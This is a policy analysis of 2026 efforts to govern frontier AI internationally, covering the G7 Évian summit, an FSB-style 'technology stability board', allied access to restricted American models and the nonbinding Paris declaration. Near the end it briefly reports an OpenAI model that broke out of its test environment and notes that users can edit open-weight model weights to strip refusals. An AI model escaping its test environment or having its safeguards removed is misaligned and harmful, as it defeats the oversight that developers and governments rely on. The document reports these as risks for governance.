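The G7 countries founded the FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999. It brought together officials from a small group of rich economies, a membership that was too narrow after the 2008 crash. At their London summit in April 2009, the G20 leaders replaced it with the FSB and admitted the large emerging economies. Carney became chair in November 2011 and later began a second three-year term, according to WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman*. He remained chair until 2018.

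The Financial Stability Board's members include finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from the EU and 24 countries and territories, including China and Russia. Organisations such as the International Monetary Fund are also members. The members decide by consensus. The board's chairs have come from Italy, Canada, the United States, the Netherlands and Britain. A small secretariat in Basel, Switzerland, supports the members' work.

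The FSB's charter creates no legal rights or duties, and the FSB cannot fine a bank or overrule a government. Its members promise to put the agreed standards into their own law and to let the others check whether they have done so. In a peer review, experts from several member countries send questions to the regulators under review, study their rules and write a draft report. All the members then discuss the draft, and the FSB publishes the report with recommendations. The IMF and the World Bank also assess members' financial systems.

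This puts economic pressure on regulators as well as embarrassing them. A bank from a country with weak rules may have to pay more to borrow, and foreign regulators can restrict its branches. Each government therefore benefits when others trust its supervision. But the pressure is weakest on a country whose market everyone else needs, which in AI is the United States.

### From an FSB text to national rules

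The FSB's 2015 standard on loss-absorbing capacity dealt with banks that governments had felt obliged to rescue in 2008. It requires each of the world's about 30 most important banks to have enough shareholders' money and long-term debt to cover its losses if it fails. The authorities can cancel the debt or turn it into shares, so that investors pay for the failure instead of taxpayers and the bank can stay open.

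The standard sets two minimums, and a bank has to meet whichever is higher. From 2022, the minimums are 18% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones, and 6.75% of its total exposure, which ignores differences in risk. Take a bank with risk-weighted assets of $1,000 billion and a total exposure of $2,500 billion:

- 18% of $1,000 billion is $180 billion.
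- 6.75% of $2,500 billion is about $169 billion.

The bank therefore needs $180 billion. Suppose it has $100 billion of shareholders' money and $80 billion of suitable debt, and then loses $110 billion. The shareholders lose all $100 billion and the lenders lose $10 billion. The authorities turn the other $70 billion of debt into shares, so the bank reopens with new owners and $70 billion of capital.

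No bank had to do any of this because the FSB said so. The G20 leaders asked for a proposal in September 2013. The FSB published a draft in November 2014 and the final standard a year later, during Carney's second term, and the leaders endorsed it that month. National authorities then had to write it into rules of their own:

| | Instrument | Share of risk-weighted assets | Share of total exposure | Start |
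|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB | Standard of November 2015, not binding | 16%, then 18% | 6%, then 6.75% | January 2019 and January 2022 |
| United States | Federal Reserve rule of December 2016 | 18% | 7.5% | January 2019 |
| EU | Regulation of May 2019 | 16%, then 18% | 6%, then 6.75% | June 2019 and January 2022 |
| Canada | Bank supervisor's orders of August 2018 | 21.5%, including buffers that the others add separately | 6.75% | November 2021 |
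| China | Regulators' rule of October 2021 | 16%, then 18% | 6%, then 6.75% | January 2025 and January 2028 |

The American rule was stricter than the FSB's text and would require the bank in the example to have 7.5% of $2,500 billion, or $187.5 billion, before buffers. The EU missed the first deadline by several months. China had six more years than the rich countries because the FSB had given banks from emerging economies a later deadline. This concession delayed the rule for some of the largest banks, but it kept China within the same system.

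The standard's record in a crisis is mixed. Switzerland had adopted it, but when Credit Suisse, one of the banks it covers, collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss government instead arranged a takeover by UBS with public guarantees. Regulators wiped out about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds but spared the larger amount of debt that they could have converted into shares.

### What AI would need

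For the FSB model to work for AI, each important member would need a regulator with legal power over developers. When the FSB agreed its bank standard, the Federal Reserve could already make rules for American banks. In June 2026 the American government had a voluntary testing scheme for frontier models and an export order against one company. Canada had a bill before Parliament that would make chatbot companies act responsibly towards users, for instance when someone is suicidal, which is a different matter from testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks. Neither country had a domestic rule that could have put an international standard into effect.

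Regulators would also need a way to measure the danger of an AI model. Banks publish accounts, and regulators had spent decades agreeing on how to weigh banks' risks before the FSB set its 18% standard. No comparable measure exists for AI. Members could begin with narrow tests, such as whether a model can break into a set of practice networks without help, and agree on a score above which a developer must add safeguards. Like the early rules on bank capital, these tests would be cruder than the FSB's standard, and they would need replacing often.

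The arrangement would have to protect countries that use a model but don't regulate its developer. The bank standard addresses a similar problem by requiring a large bank to place part of its loss-absorbing money in its major foreign subsidiaries, usually 75% to 90% of what each would need if it stood alone. This gives the foreign regulator some protection if the authorities at home look after their own customers first.

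In AI, an equivalent might be a promise of notice before a government cuts off foreign hospitals and utilities from a model, or a copy of the model on jointly controlled servers in the allied country. A local copy would protect users better, but it would also give thieves another place to steal the model's weights. Either measure would have mattered more to Canada in June than a seat on a standards committee, but neither appears in the accounts of what Carney said at the lunch.

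The main weakness of the FSB model is that it is slow. Banks had to meet the first minimum requirement more than five years after the G20's request, and the full standard more than eight years after it. Amodei and Altman had told the leaders to expect extraordinarily powerful systems within about two years. A board for AI could move faster by adopting provisional tests, but legislatures would still have to give someone the power to enforce them.

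### The technology stability board

By the summer, the existing FSB was paying attention to frontier AI, though mainly as a danger to banks. In June it consulted on 12 practices for financial firms that use AI (RegTech Analyst, *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*). The FSB had not designed them to deal directly with the risks of frontier models, according to FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026). In a letter published on 31 August, its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers about AI-enabled cyberattacks and asked authorities to support the safe release of models (Financial Stability Board, 2026). But the FSB's members supervise banks and markets, so they have little authority over AI laboratories.

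In mid-September Carney said a global "technology stability" body like the FSB would make sense. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that his AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the subject with other G20 countries on 18 September and raised an international "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. Solomon did not name any country that had agreed to join.

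Solomon said the board would evaluate AI models before their release. This goes well beyond the role of the FSB, which reviews regulators and leaves them to inspect the banks. A board that examined models itself would need specialist testers, a lot of computing power and secure access to unreleased systems. It would also have to decide what happens when a model fails, and Solomon is not reported to have addressed this. A more achievable design would leave the testing to national institutes and have the board compare their methods and check their work. That would be closer to the FSB's role, and the United States would not have to hand its companies' unreleased models to an international staff.

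Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were meanwhile discussing an industry organisation to test advanced models before deployment, and attributes the idea to Hassabis's July essay. This plan and Canada's could fit together if the industry body ran the tests and Canada's board checked them on behalf of governments. Otherwise, a developer might face two sets of tests and would prefer the industry body's, which it had helped to write.

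Canada made more definite progress with Britain. On 13 October the two governments renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). They agreed to develop compatible security standards and to share information, with sensitive reports going through the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Their AI safety institutes are to hold regular exchanges on new capabilities and testing methods, and to explore swapping staff and coordinating evaluations.

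This is useful groundwork for a larger body, because two institutes that test the same model in the same way can find out why their results differ. But the partnership doesn't give either institute the right to see a model before its release or to block the release. The joint statement describes Solomon's meeting of 18 September but doesn't mention the technology stability board. It also says that Britain will put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 would be a natural place to found the board, since its leaders founded the FSB, but founding it there would bring China and Russia into the negotiations.

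Carney at least seemed willing to work with China. He met Xi in Shenzhen on 17 November, during the Asia-Pacific economies' summit. The Canadian account of the meeting recorded an agreement to strengthen cooperation but no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). EconoTimes also cites a report by the news agency AFP that Carney proposed ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. On 18 November he called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026). By early December, the technology stability board had no publicly known members, charter or budget.

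## How France, the EU, Britain and the Trump administration responded

The other governments at Évian committed to even less than Carney did. European leaders asked for common standards and continued use of American models, and mostly avoided saying who should be in charge. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading the world in AI, but there is no known report that he accepted the role Amodei and Hassabis wanted for his country.

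### Macron's platform of democracies

At his closing press conference, Macron announced that "a number of democracies" would build a platform for cooperation over the coming months. They would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about the models' effects on cybersecurity and security more broadly. Ministers were to complete the plan in September. In his opening statement, he said the members would set the standards jointly, and he did not describe the platform as US-led.

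He shared Amodei's aim of keeping frontier models away from authoritarian regimes. But he did not propose a chip embargo, and on 11 June he had brought China into a video conference with the G7 and its guests about global economic imbalances.

Macron presented the platform as a step beyond the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which France and Canada launched and the OECD hosts. That partnership brings governments and experts together to study AI but has no authority over developers. Macron wanted to "go further", but he did not explain in his statement who would check models against the common standards or what would happen if one failed.

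Macron said of the 12 June order that it was "a good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but "a bad thing" that their reaction was in some respects "strictly nationalist", according to the Associated Press report in Arab News, *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026). When a reporter asked whether the allies had requested access to Anthropic's models, Macron said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, Newsday reported.

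Macron's main argument to Washington was commercial. He said nobody would buy American AI if they feared that it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). This is truer of future contracts than of present ones, because an organisation that already depends on an American model has few equally good alternatives. Macron also promised more money for French AI companies in case cooperation broke down. His prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said more bluntly that France could not rely on the "goodwill of certain partners" who were able to cut off access (quoted in ICTbusiness, *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*).

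### The EU, Britain and other governments

The EU had made its position public before the lunch. In *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa* on 15 June, von der Leyen (2026) compared testing AI models before release with testing aircraft and medical devices. She wanted the G7 countries to exchange information and their independent evaluators to cooperate. This would require little change in the EU, where the AI law already obliges developers to test their models and inform regulators, but more in the United States, where testing was voluntary.

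At the lunch she again used aviation as her example, saying that the EU and the United States were world leaders in aviation safety and could also show the way in AI, according to Reuters. American and European aviation regulators accept much of each other's work, but each keeps the right to make its own decision. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the EU's regulator grounded the aircraft a day before its American counterpart did, and it carried out its own review before letting the plane fly again. A similar arrangement for AI would let the EU rely on American tests most of the time and still refuse a model that the United States had approved.

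Von der Leyen praised American efforts to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly, and did not complain about the order of 12 June. She called it a "mutual interest" for Europeans to be able to use the best models, and said Europe and the United States had a common responsibility to lead, according to dpa's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). The Commission's tech sovereignty spokesman, Thomas Regnier, was less diplomatic. He challenged anyone to find a more trusted partner than Europe, Bertuzzi reported, and called the episode further proof that the EU had to become more technologically independent.

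Keir Starmer, Britain's prime minister, agreed at the lunch that standards were urgent. According to *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders*, he did not say whether experts or governments should decide on them, or which framework he preferred. This left Britain free to support any of the plans. He told the room that governments had to protect children and free speech while also advancing AI, and that if they could not do both they would "lose the consent of the public". He had announced a social media ban for under-16s that same week. His point about consent bears on the choice of plan, since a parliament would struggle to defend rules that voters saw as a deal between Washington and a few American companies.

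The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with the American government because the technology's potential should be available to all countries, The National reported. He added that Europe needed to catch up. Taken literally, "all countries" includes many outside a coalition of democracies, though Merz was probably thinking of Europe's access.

Other leaders said less about AI, at least in public. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, told reporters that Ukraine and the Middle East had dominated the summit. The main accounts of the lunch don't quote Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, on who should lead. Uljan Sharka of Domyn, an Italian executive at the lunch, came closer than any European leader to defending the American order. He said Anthropic had pushed the administration into acting by advertising how well its models found software vulnerabilities.

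India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who attended as a guest, described cyberspace as a global public good and stressed that democratic countries must have access, according to India's official summary on PMIndia. He also wanted AI to be based on inclusivity, security and the public good. His position was close to the Europeans' on access and closer to Altman's than to Amodei's on its purpose.

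### What Trump meant by leading

Trump called the lunch a "great meeting on AI" and said his administration's talks with Anthropic were "going fine", according to POLITICO. Two people who were present recalled that his remarks to the group touched on his uncle, an engineer at MIT, and strayed to the ceasefire with Iran. At his press conference, he said AI was "both great and could be bad" and needed care, and added, "We're leading the world on that," Axios reported.

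According to the same Axios report, Trump and his officials discussed a US-led effort to coordinate standards, which is evidence that the subject came up in front of him. Lehane of OpenAI, not anyone in the administration, said the United States would lead the effort.

In an interview the next day, Trump neither accepted nor rejected an American-led coalition. According to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *Marc Caputo Interviews Donald Trump for The Axios Show* (2026), Caputo told him that France had talked about an international group and that other countries wanted the United States to share more on AI. Trump replied, "Well, the problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot." He then claimed, while allowing that he might be wrong, that the highest-ranked European AI company was 187th, and criticised Europe's energy policy.

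Trump's answer shows that he and the executives used "lead" differently. Amodei and Hassabis wanted the United States to bring other democracies together and take the main responsibility for common rules. Trump meant that the United States was ahead in a race, which does not oblige it to help the countries behind it, and he treated the size of its lead as an obstacle to sharing.

The Trump administration's policy was to lead its allies in AI through exports. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Bertuzzi, aimed to make American AI the "gold standard" worldwide and to have allies build on American technology. An American standards body would fit this policy, because foreign buyers who adopt American tests will find American products easier to buy. The order of 12 June did not fit it, because it forbade allies to use technology that the plan wanted them to build on.

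### The trusted partners scheme

The allies' most concrete request was for an exemption from that order. It would have let a "limited number" of trusted partners use the most advanced American models despite the ban on foreigners, according to three diplomatic sources cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

Representatives of several countries raised the idea with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on the sidelines of the opening dinner on Monday 15 June. The partners, whether countries or companies, would use the models to build stronger defences against cyberattacks, according to a fuller version of the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post (2026). The EU also wanted access to Mythos to study the model's implications. According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), Macron had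 already discussed options with Amodei when he led talks on Wednesday with leaders and executives on how such a scheme might work.

Access would have depended heavily on whether the partners were countries or companies. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt wants to scan its systems with Mythos and employs a software contractor in Bangalore. If Germany were the partner, its government could vouch for the bank and thousands of other German organisations at once. The contractor would remain shut out unless India also qualified. If the bank were the partner, Washington could approve it together with its contractor, but every hospital and water company in Germany would need its own approval. Large firms with lobbyists in Washington would probably get theirs first.

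The diplomats gave the United States a reason to agree, though none described what it would receive in return. Sources quoted by The National argued that if Washington did not want China to catch up with American and European technology, it should set up trusted partners to exchange innovations. Macron also made a commercial argument, that allies would keep buying. A White House official replied only that the administration had "an open line of communication with our allies" and remained committed to dealing with the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

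*The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, a commentary in the Arab magazine Al Majalla, expected the United States to gain much more than that. Partners would have to accept conditions of use and oversight that suited Washington, and the scheme would give some allies broad access and others limited access or none. No published term of the scheme confirms this, but it is a reasonable inference, because whoever admits partners can also expel them. By asking for an exemption, the allies would also have accepted the principle behind the order, that foreigners may use the best American models only with the US government's permission.

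The leaders discussed access but did not agree on a joint declaration, dpa reported. Macron said he expected progress within weeks. On 30 June the American government lifted its controls on both models, so no one needed an exemption any longer. The reports from the summit include no approved partner, conditions or starting date. As far as the public record shows, the controls ended before governments had worked out the scheme, and an ally would have no agreed procedure to follow if Washington issued a similar order.

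### Who would own the standards

Arthur Mensch argued most directly against American leadership. Because most of the West's frontier laboratories are American, he expected American companies to want control of the standards too. He told POLITICO that their argument was "Trust us", followed by a promise to set standards at home and export them. He warned that American firms could become unassailable abroad if they both owned and enforced the standards.

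Whoever owns a standard decides what models must be tested for and when the tests change. If an American body revised its tests every quarter, as Hassabis suggested, the companies that helped write them would know about the changes in advance. Mistral might learn of them only on the day of publication and have to postpone a release. Al Majalla points out that tests, audits and legal compliance also cost a small company proportionately more than a large one.

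Enforcing an AI standard means deciding which companies may sell their models. Mistral, for example, could fail an American test because it doesn't record its model's reasoning in the required form. If German ministries had come to treat the American certificate as proof of safety, the company could then lose customers in Berlin even though no European authority had found anything wrong with its model.

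Allies could let an American body write most of the tests while each government decided for itself what to do with the results. The EU is well placed to make its own decisions because its AI law already gives it regulators and a legal basis. A European regulator would treat an American certificate as evidence but make the final decision for the European market. Mensch's warning applies most to countries that have no regulator of their own and would have to accept the American verdict.

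Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia was more hopeful. He told POLITICO that standards would probably have the "highest impact" of the ideas discussed and would be "the most realistic to agree on". His company makes AI video software and does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to build the strongest general model, which may be why he worried less about who wrote the tests.

The evidence from the lunch supports Riparbelli on what was realistic. Altman, Hassabis, Macron and Starmer all asked for standards or called them urgent, and von der Leyen wanted evaluators to work together, whereas only Amodei is reported to have asked for the chip terms. But governments can easily agree on the need for standards before anyone has written them. The G7 had already been able to agree on a code of conduct for the same companies in 2023 because the code was voluntary. Riparbelli's view of what the leaders could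 accept is compatible with Mensch's view of who would profit once they had accepted it.

### Whether allies can rely on the United States

The order of 12 June gave the allies good reason for doubt, because it came without warning and applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence agency. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that Europe, Canada and others "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lose access to advanced models.

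Asked in the interview of 18 June whether Anthropic and Amodei were a threat to national security, Trump answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." Axios (2026) observed that the company had received treatment usually reserved for foreign adversaries. The president had changed his mind about a major supplier within days, and foreign users had no say in the process and no way to appeal. That same week, he threatened a 100% tariff on French wine unless France dropped its tax on digital companies. Nobody reported that he linked AI access to the tax, but a government that uses wine tariffs to bargain over taxes might one day use access to AI models the same way. Cutting off a model that runs a hospital's defences would be a much stronger threat than a tariff on wine.

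The allies hardly mentioned the suspension at the lunch. Mensch said that it "wasn't addressed head-on" and that people approached it through supply chains. POLITICO took the friendly mood as a sign that the affair might revive international efforts on AI. A simpler explanation is that the Europeans wanted trusted partner status. The National reported beforehand that they would probably lobby for it and avoid the feud, and they had already raised access with Lutnick in private. Their politeness is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied. It also had a drawback, because no leader is known to have asked Trump, in front of the others, to promise notice before the next suspension.

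Mensch's answer at the lunch was interdependence. He argued that if each side supplies something the other cannot do without, both have a reason to keep trade flowing. Europe has something of the kind in the Dutch machines that advanced chip factories need, but US dependence on those machines in June did not prevent the order.

Europe's other response is to build alternatives. The European Commission has proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies, and it plans "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training and running advanced models. Bitter counts hundreds of billions of dollars in programmes for technological independence across the G7, though some of his examples, such as France's PROQCIMA, concern quantum computers and would not replace a language model. European governments also disagree about how much to spend.

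Europe is starting from far behind. Nearly eight in ten of the AI companies founded in the G7 in 2025 were American, according to Stanford's AI Index (cited in Fortune, 2026). The gigafactories will most likely run on American chips, which leaves Europe as exposed as Canada. If Amodei's and Altman's forecasts are right, most of the European projects will also arrive too late. A weaker European model would still provide the kind of backup Carney wanted and improve Europe's bargaining position. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, wanted cooperation with the United States "from a position of strength".

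Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026), published two days after the summit, made a bolder proposal. It argues that the G7 can use its influence only if members trust one another and no subject is off limits, and that neither has been true since Trump's return. It calls for a permanent alliance of market economies without the United States or China, built on ties between the EU and the CPTPP, a trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada and Britain. Such an alliance would have few frontier AI laboratories to regulate at home, but it could require foreign developers to pass its tests before selling in its very large market. A developer or the US government could respond by withholding the model, and events in June showed how damaging that would be.

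Supporters of American leadership have a good reply to all this. The laboratories will remain under American law whether or not anyone calls the United States the leader, so American decisions will affect allies even if they refuse to join. The allies can only choose whether those decisions follow agreed rules. In June the Commerce Department acted alone, with no common test, no shared scale of danger and no duty to consult. Common standards would at least have required it to explain why a model that passed them was too dangerous for Canadians. Lehane's suggestion that standards would be a route to continued access rests on much the same reasoning. Washington would also have a reason to follow the rules, since it wants allies to keep buying American AI.

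The reply is more persuasive about why the allies should want the United States inside an agreement than about why it should be in charge of one. Brookings offers as a model the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards risk being blacklisted, which makes foreign banks wary of doing business with them. The United States is a powerful member but does not set the standards alone. Even so, when the task force found in 2016 that American rules on identifying the real owners of companies fell short, it did not blacklist the United States. An AI body would also have difficulty enforcing standards against its strongest member, especially if that member held the chair. Protecting foreign users from a repeat of 12 June would require American law to make the Commerce Department give notice and reasons.

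## Why no binding agreement followed

No report of the Évian summit mentions a draft agreement on frontier AI, and without one the leaders had nothing to sign on 17 June. Governments had produced several texts by early December, but all were voluntary. The most likely reason is that the United States wanted to stay free to decide case by case, while the other governments had little legal power over American laboratories and wanted a quick result.

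### What the leaders signed

Macron listed the nine statements at his closing press conference. They cover geopolitics, cancer, an Ebola outbreak, international partnerships, critical minerals, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and the safety of minors online. The AI passages that commentators have since quoted come from the statements on growth and on minors.

The leaders at Évian issued nine joint statements, more than European officials had expected, and agreed even on Ukraine. Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina (2026), in *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian*, recall that in 2025 the Canadian hosts fell back on a chair's summary after Trump left early. A general inability to agree with Trump is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of a text on AI.

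The growth statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published, covers AI and quantum technology in the same paragraph. The leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including its effects on finance, productivity and jobs. Financial supervisors, large financial institutions and technology companies would take part. The leaders also asked the G7 cyber expert group to share more information and identify good practice in light of recent frontier models, though only "as appropriate". They set no deadline and requested no report. By contrast, they called on the IMF and the OECD in the same statement to monitor and report on how national policies contribute to trade imbalances, and in the text on minors they told ministers to assess progress by the end of the year.

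techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that officials would be "assessing" how frontier models could affect financial stability. That is a little stronger than the leaders' own verb, "discuss".

The cyber expert group consists of specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors. It had already issued a statement on AI, published by HM Treasury (2025) in October 2025, that encouraged governments to follow the technology, work with companies and universities, and address new cybersecurity risks early. The leaders were thus asking it to continue this work. If a bank in Milan discovered that an AI agent had broken into its payment system by a new method, the Italian authorities could describe the method to the group, and Canadian banks could fix the same weakness before anyone used it against them. But the group does not supervise AI developers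 and could not make one change its model.

The growth statement also calls on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions". The American government joined this call five days after its 12 June order against Anthropic. The call appears in a passage about energy and commodities, so it is not a promise about AI. The leaders adopted no similar sentence about AI models, though one would have been the simplest response to the order.

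Commentary on the summit has read the leaders' text on minors too broadly. Bitter, writing for the G7 Research Group, reported that the leaders had unanimously agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, which sounds like the tests that Hassabis and Altman had asked for. He left out the purpose that the leaders gave at the end of the sentence, which was "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". The leaders also committed to less than he suggests. They observed that research and policy benefit from such evaluations, and undertook to support them.

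The phrase therefore concerns children's safety online. It could cover a frontier model that children talk to, but only the model's safety for children. For example, evaluators in two countries might use the same method to test how a chatbot answers a 13-year-old who mentions self-harm, but this test would not show whether the model can break into a power grid.

The other AI passages in that text cover the same subject. The leaders wanted chatbots to have protective settings by default, with parental controls and age checks, and supported work on labelling synthetic images. They used their strongest language on sexual images of children, whose prohibition they called "non-negotiable" in the development of AI. They agreed easily on this because their countries already treated child abuse material as a crime. They had no similar shared law to restate on the dangers that Amodei, Hassabis and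 Altman had described at lunch.

### Five explanations for June

The lack of a draft explains most of what happened on the day. Macron described the lunch as a discussion and the platform of democracies as something to build "over the coming months". By contrast, the G7 had begun work on its critical minerals statement under Canada's presidency in 2025, and by the summit officials had assembled 195 projects worth €64 billion for the leaders to approve. Hassabis and Altman did not publish detailed plans until July, and the order that made access urgent came on the Friday before the summit. It is safe to infer that the leaders' negotiators could not have settled a new text over that weekend.

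The G7 cannot make law, so a summit statement would not have bound any company, but its leaders can promise to legislate at home. In June 2021 the G7 finance ministers backed a minimum tax of at least 15% on large companies' profits. More than 130 countries accepted a plan that October, the EU adopted a directive in December 2022, and Britain, Japan and Canada passed their own laws. Within about three years, the promise had become binding in much of the world. The United States never adopted the rules, and in June 2025 the rest of the G7 agreed to exempt American groups from the main ones. At Évian the leaders could have made a similar promise to legislate on testing frontier models, though the most important country might again have stayed out.

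American policy best explains why no binding agreement followed. The administration had chosen voluntary testing two weeks before the summit and kept to it afterwards. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reports that officials reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before its release under a framework the White House does not plan to publish. Altman said the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." A binding international standard would have required Washington to disclose what it tests for and accept a common pass mark.

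The US administration did not object to compulsion itself, as Anthropic learned on 12 June. It seems to have wanted the discretion to rely on cooperation in normal times and issue orders when it saw fit. G7 statements need unanimity, so American reluctance would have been enough to block one on frontier models. No source reports that American negotiators rejected a text. It is more likely that the other governments knew the United States would refuse and did not propose one.

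No binding agreement followed partly because the allies were in a weak bargaining position. They wanted access that Washington could refuse, and had little to offer for it that week. They also distrusted the United States, and the order "loomed large" over the lunch, according to Bertuzzi and colleagues. Distrust was a good reason to refuse American leadership, but on its own it should have led to more demands for legal commitments, because a government that fears being cut off has every reason to want a binding promise of notice.

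The executives' disagreements were the least important reason. *Évian 2026* (2026), an analysis by the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, reports that the executives had different visions for AI and that the meeting created no formal institutional arrangements. These differences may have made it harder to pick one plan, but the executives had no vote. All three wanted common tests, so the leading laboratories would have supported a statement limited to testing.

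### From September to the G20

Ministers were due to complete Macron's platform in September, but no finished plan emerged that month. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. France was not among them, according to the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Canada raised its technology stability board with the other G7 ministers on 22 September, BNN Bloomberg reported, but no joint text is known to have followed.

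The United States made its own arrangement without allied governments. On 29 September, the White House concluded a nonbinding accord with American companies. The accord led to the December deadlines for hiring outside auditors.

No law punishes a company that misses the December deadline. These promises may still have more force than most voluntary ones, because the US government had switched off two of Anthropic's products in June and could do something similar again. But this pressure depends on what officials think at the time, and it gives foreign users no rights. A hospital in Lyon may benefit if an auditor finds a fault in a model it uses, yet it cannot demand to see the audit. The accord probably also made an international agreement less urgent for Washington, which now had promises directly from the companies.

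The G7's digital and technology ministers met online on 20 October, chaired by France. All members, including the United States, took part, as did the EU and the OECD. The meeting produced a chair's statement, in which the host reports the discussion on its own authority. This was a weaker form than the joint declaration the ministers had issued in May. The most detailed account is *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), which is in Japanese and based on the Japanese government's provisional translation of the statement.

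The October statement addresses the concerns raised at the lunch more closely than anything the leaders adopted at Évian. It divides the dangers of frontier models into two groups. The first is security weaknesses and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and the second is deliberate misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before a model reaches the market. The chair recorded a need for G7 members to coordinate how they share information about risks and incidents.

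The means were modest, with governments drawing on existing bodies such as the international network of AI testing institutes, the main standards organisations and the OECD, and developers cooperating voluntarily. Governments would also use the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which had grown from 19 organisations in April 2025 to 31 in October 2026. 春夏冬 observes that relying on existing work suits Japan, which started that process and would otherwise have to compete for influence over a new institution. Other members had similar reasons to protect forums they already belonged to.

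The ministers also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's response to serious and fast-moving AI developments. The G7's digital officials, cybersecurity agencies, financial cyber experts and foreign ministries each have a separate group. If a hostile state were using a frontier model to empty bank accounts, each group would be responsible for part of the response, but none could direct the others. A high-level group could bring the responsible people together within hours. The chair's statement presents this high-level group as one of several options and specifies no date, members or powers.

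France then turned to a wider group, and on 9 November obtained the declaration described below. The G20, which includes China, Russia and India, is wider still. The United States holds its presidency in 2026 and plans to host the leaders near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The American government's three themes for the year include new technology and cutting regulation, so compulsory tests are unlikely. Axios reports that when G20 commerce and technology ministers met in North Carolina, they heard the American case for leading the world in AI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, warned them against messages driven by fear. Britain is a better prospect. It takes over the presidency in 2027 and, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 that year.

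None of the texts in the table is legally binding.

| Date in 2026 | Text | Led by | Joined by | Firmest promise on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–17 June | Statement on growth | France | All G7 members, with support from Egypt, Kenya and South Korea | Officials will discuss the risks and share information |
| 15–17 June | Call on minors online | France | All G7 members, with support from Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea | Ministers will assess progress by the end of the year |
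| 29 September | White House accord | United States | American companies | Under the December deadlines, six companies will hire outside auditors |
| 20 October | Chair's statement on frontier AI | France | G7 ministers and the OECD took part | None; a high-level group is an option |
| 9 November | Paris declaration | France | Nine governments and nine companies on the list of 10 November | Developers will be able to shut down models under their control |

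### The Paris declaration

Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, most of them by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. The declaration they discussed is the closest thing to a result of the Évian lunch, which it lists among the meetings that led up to it. It also repeats the October statement's view that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are "inherently global". Other governments signed the declaration, whereas in October the chair had attributed this view only to the French presidency.

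The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by the Dutch government, commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. These risks include loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories also agree to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, except for sensitive ones, and to build a public collection that could include tests and results. A small signatory such as Sierra Leone could then look up how a model had performed without paying for its own laboratory.

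In the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose what their models can do and the known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training or internal use. The shutdown promise goes further than Hassabis's plan, and would apply to a case like the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment. It does not cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. For those, the developers only acknowledge the danger that users will remove the safeguards, for instance by editing the weights so that the model stops refusing requests.

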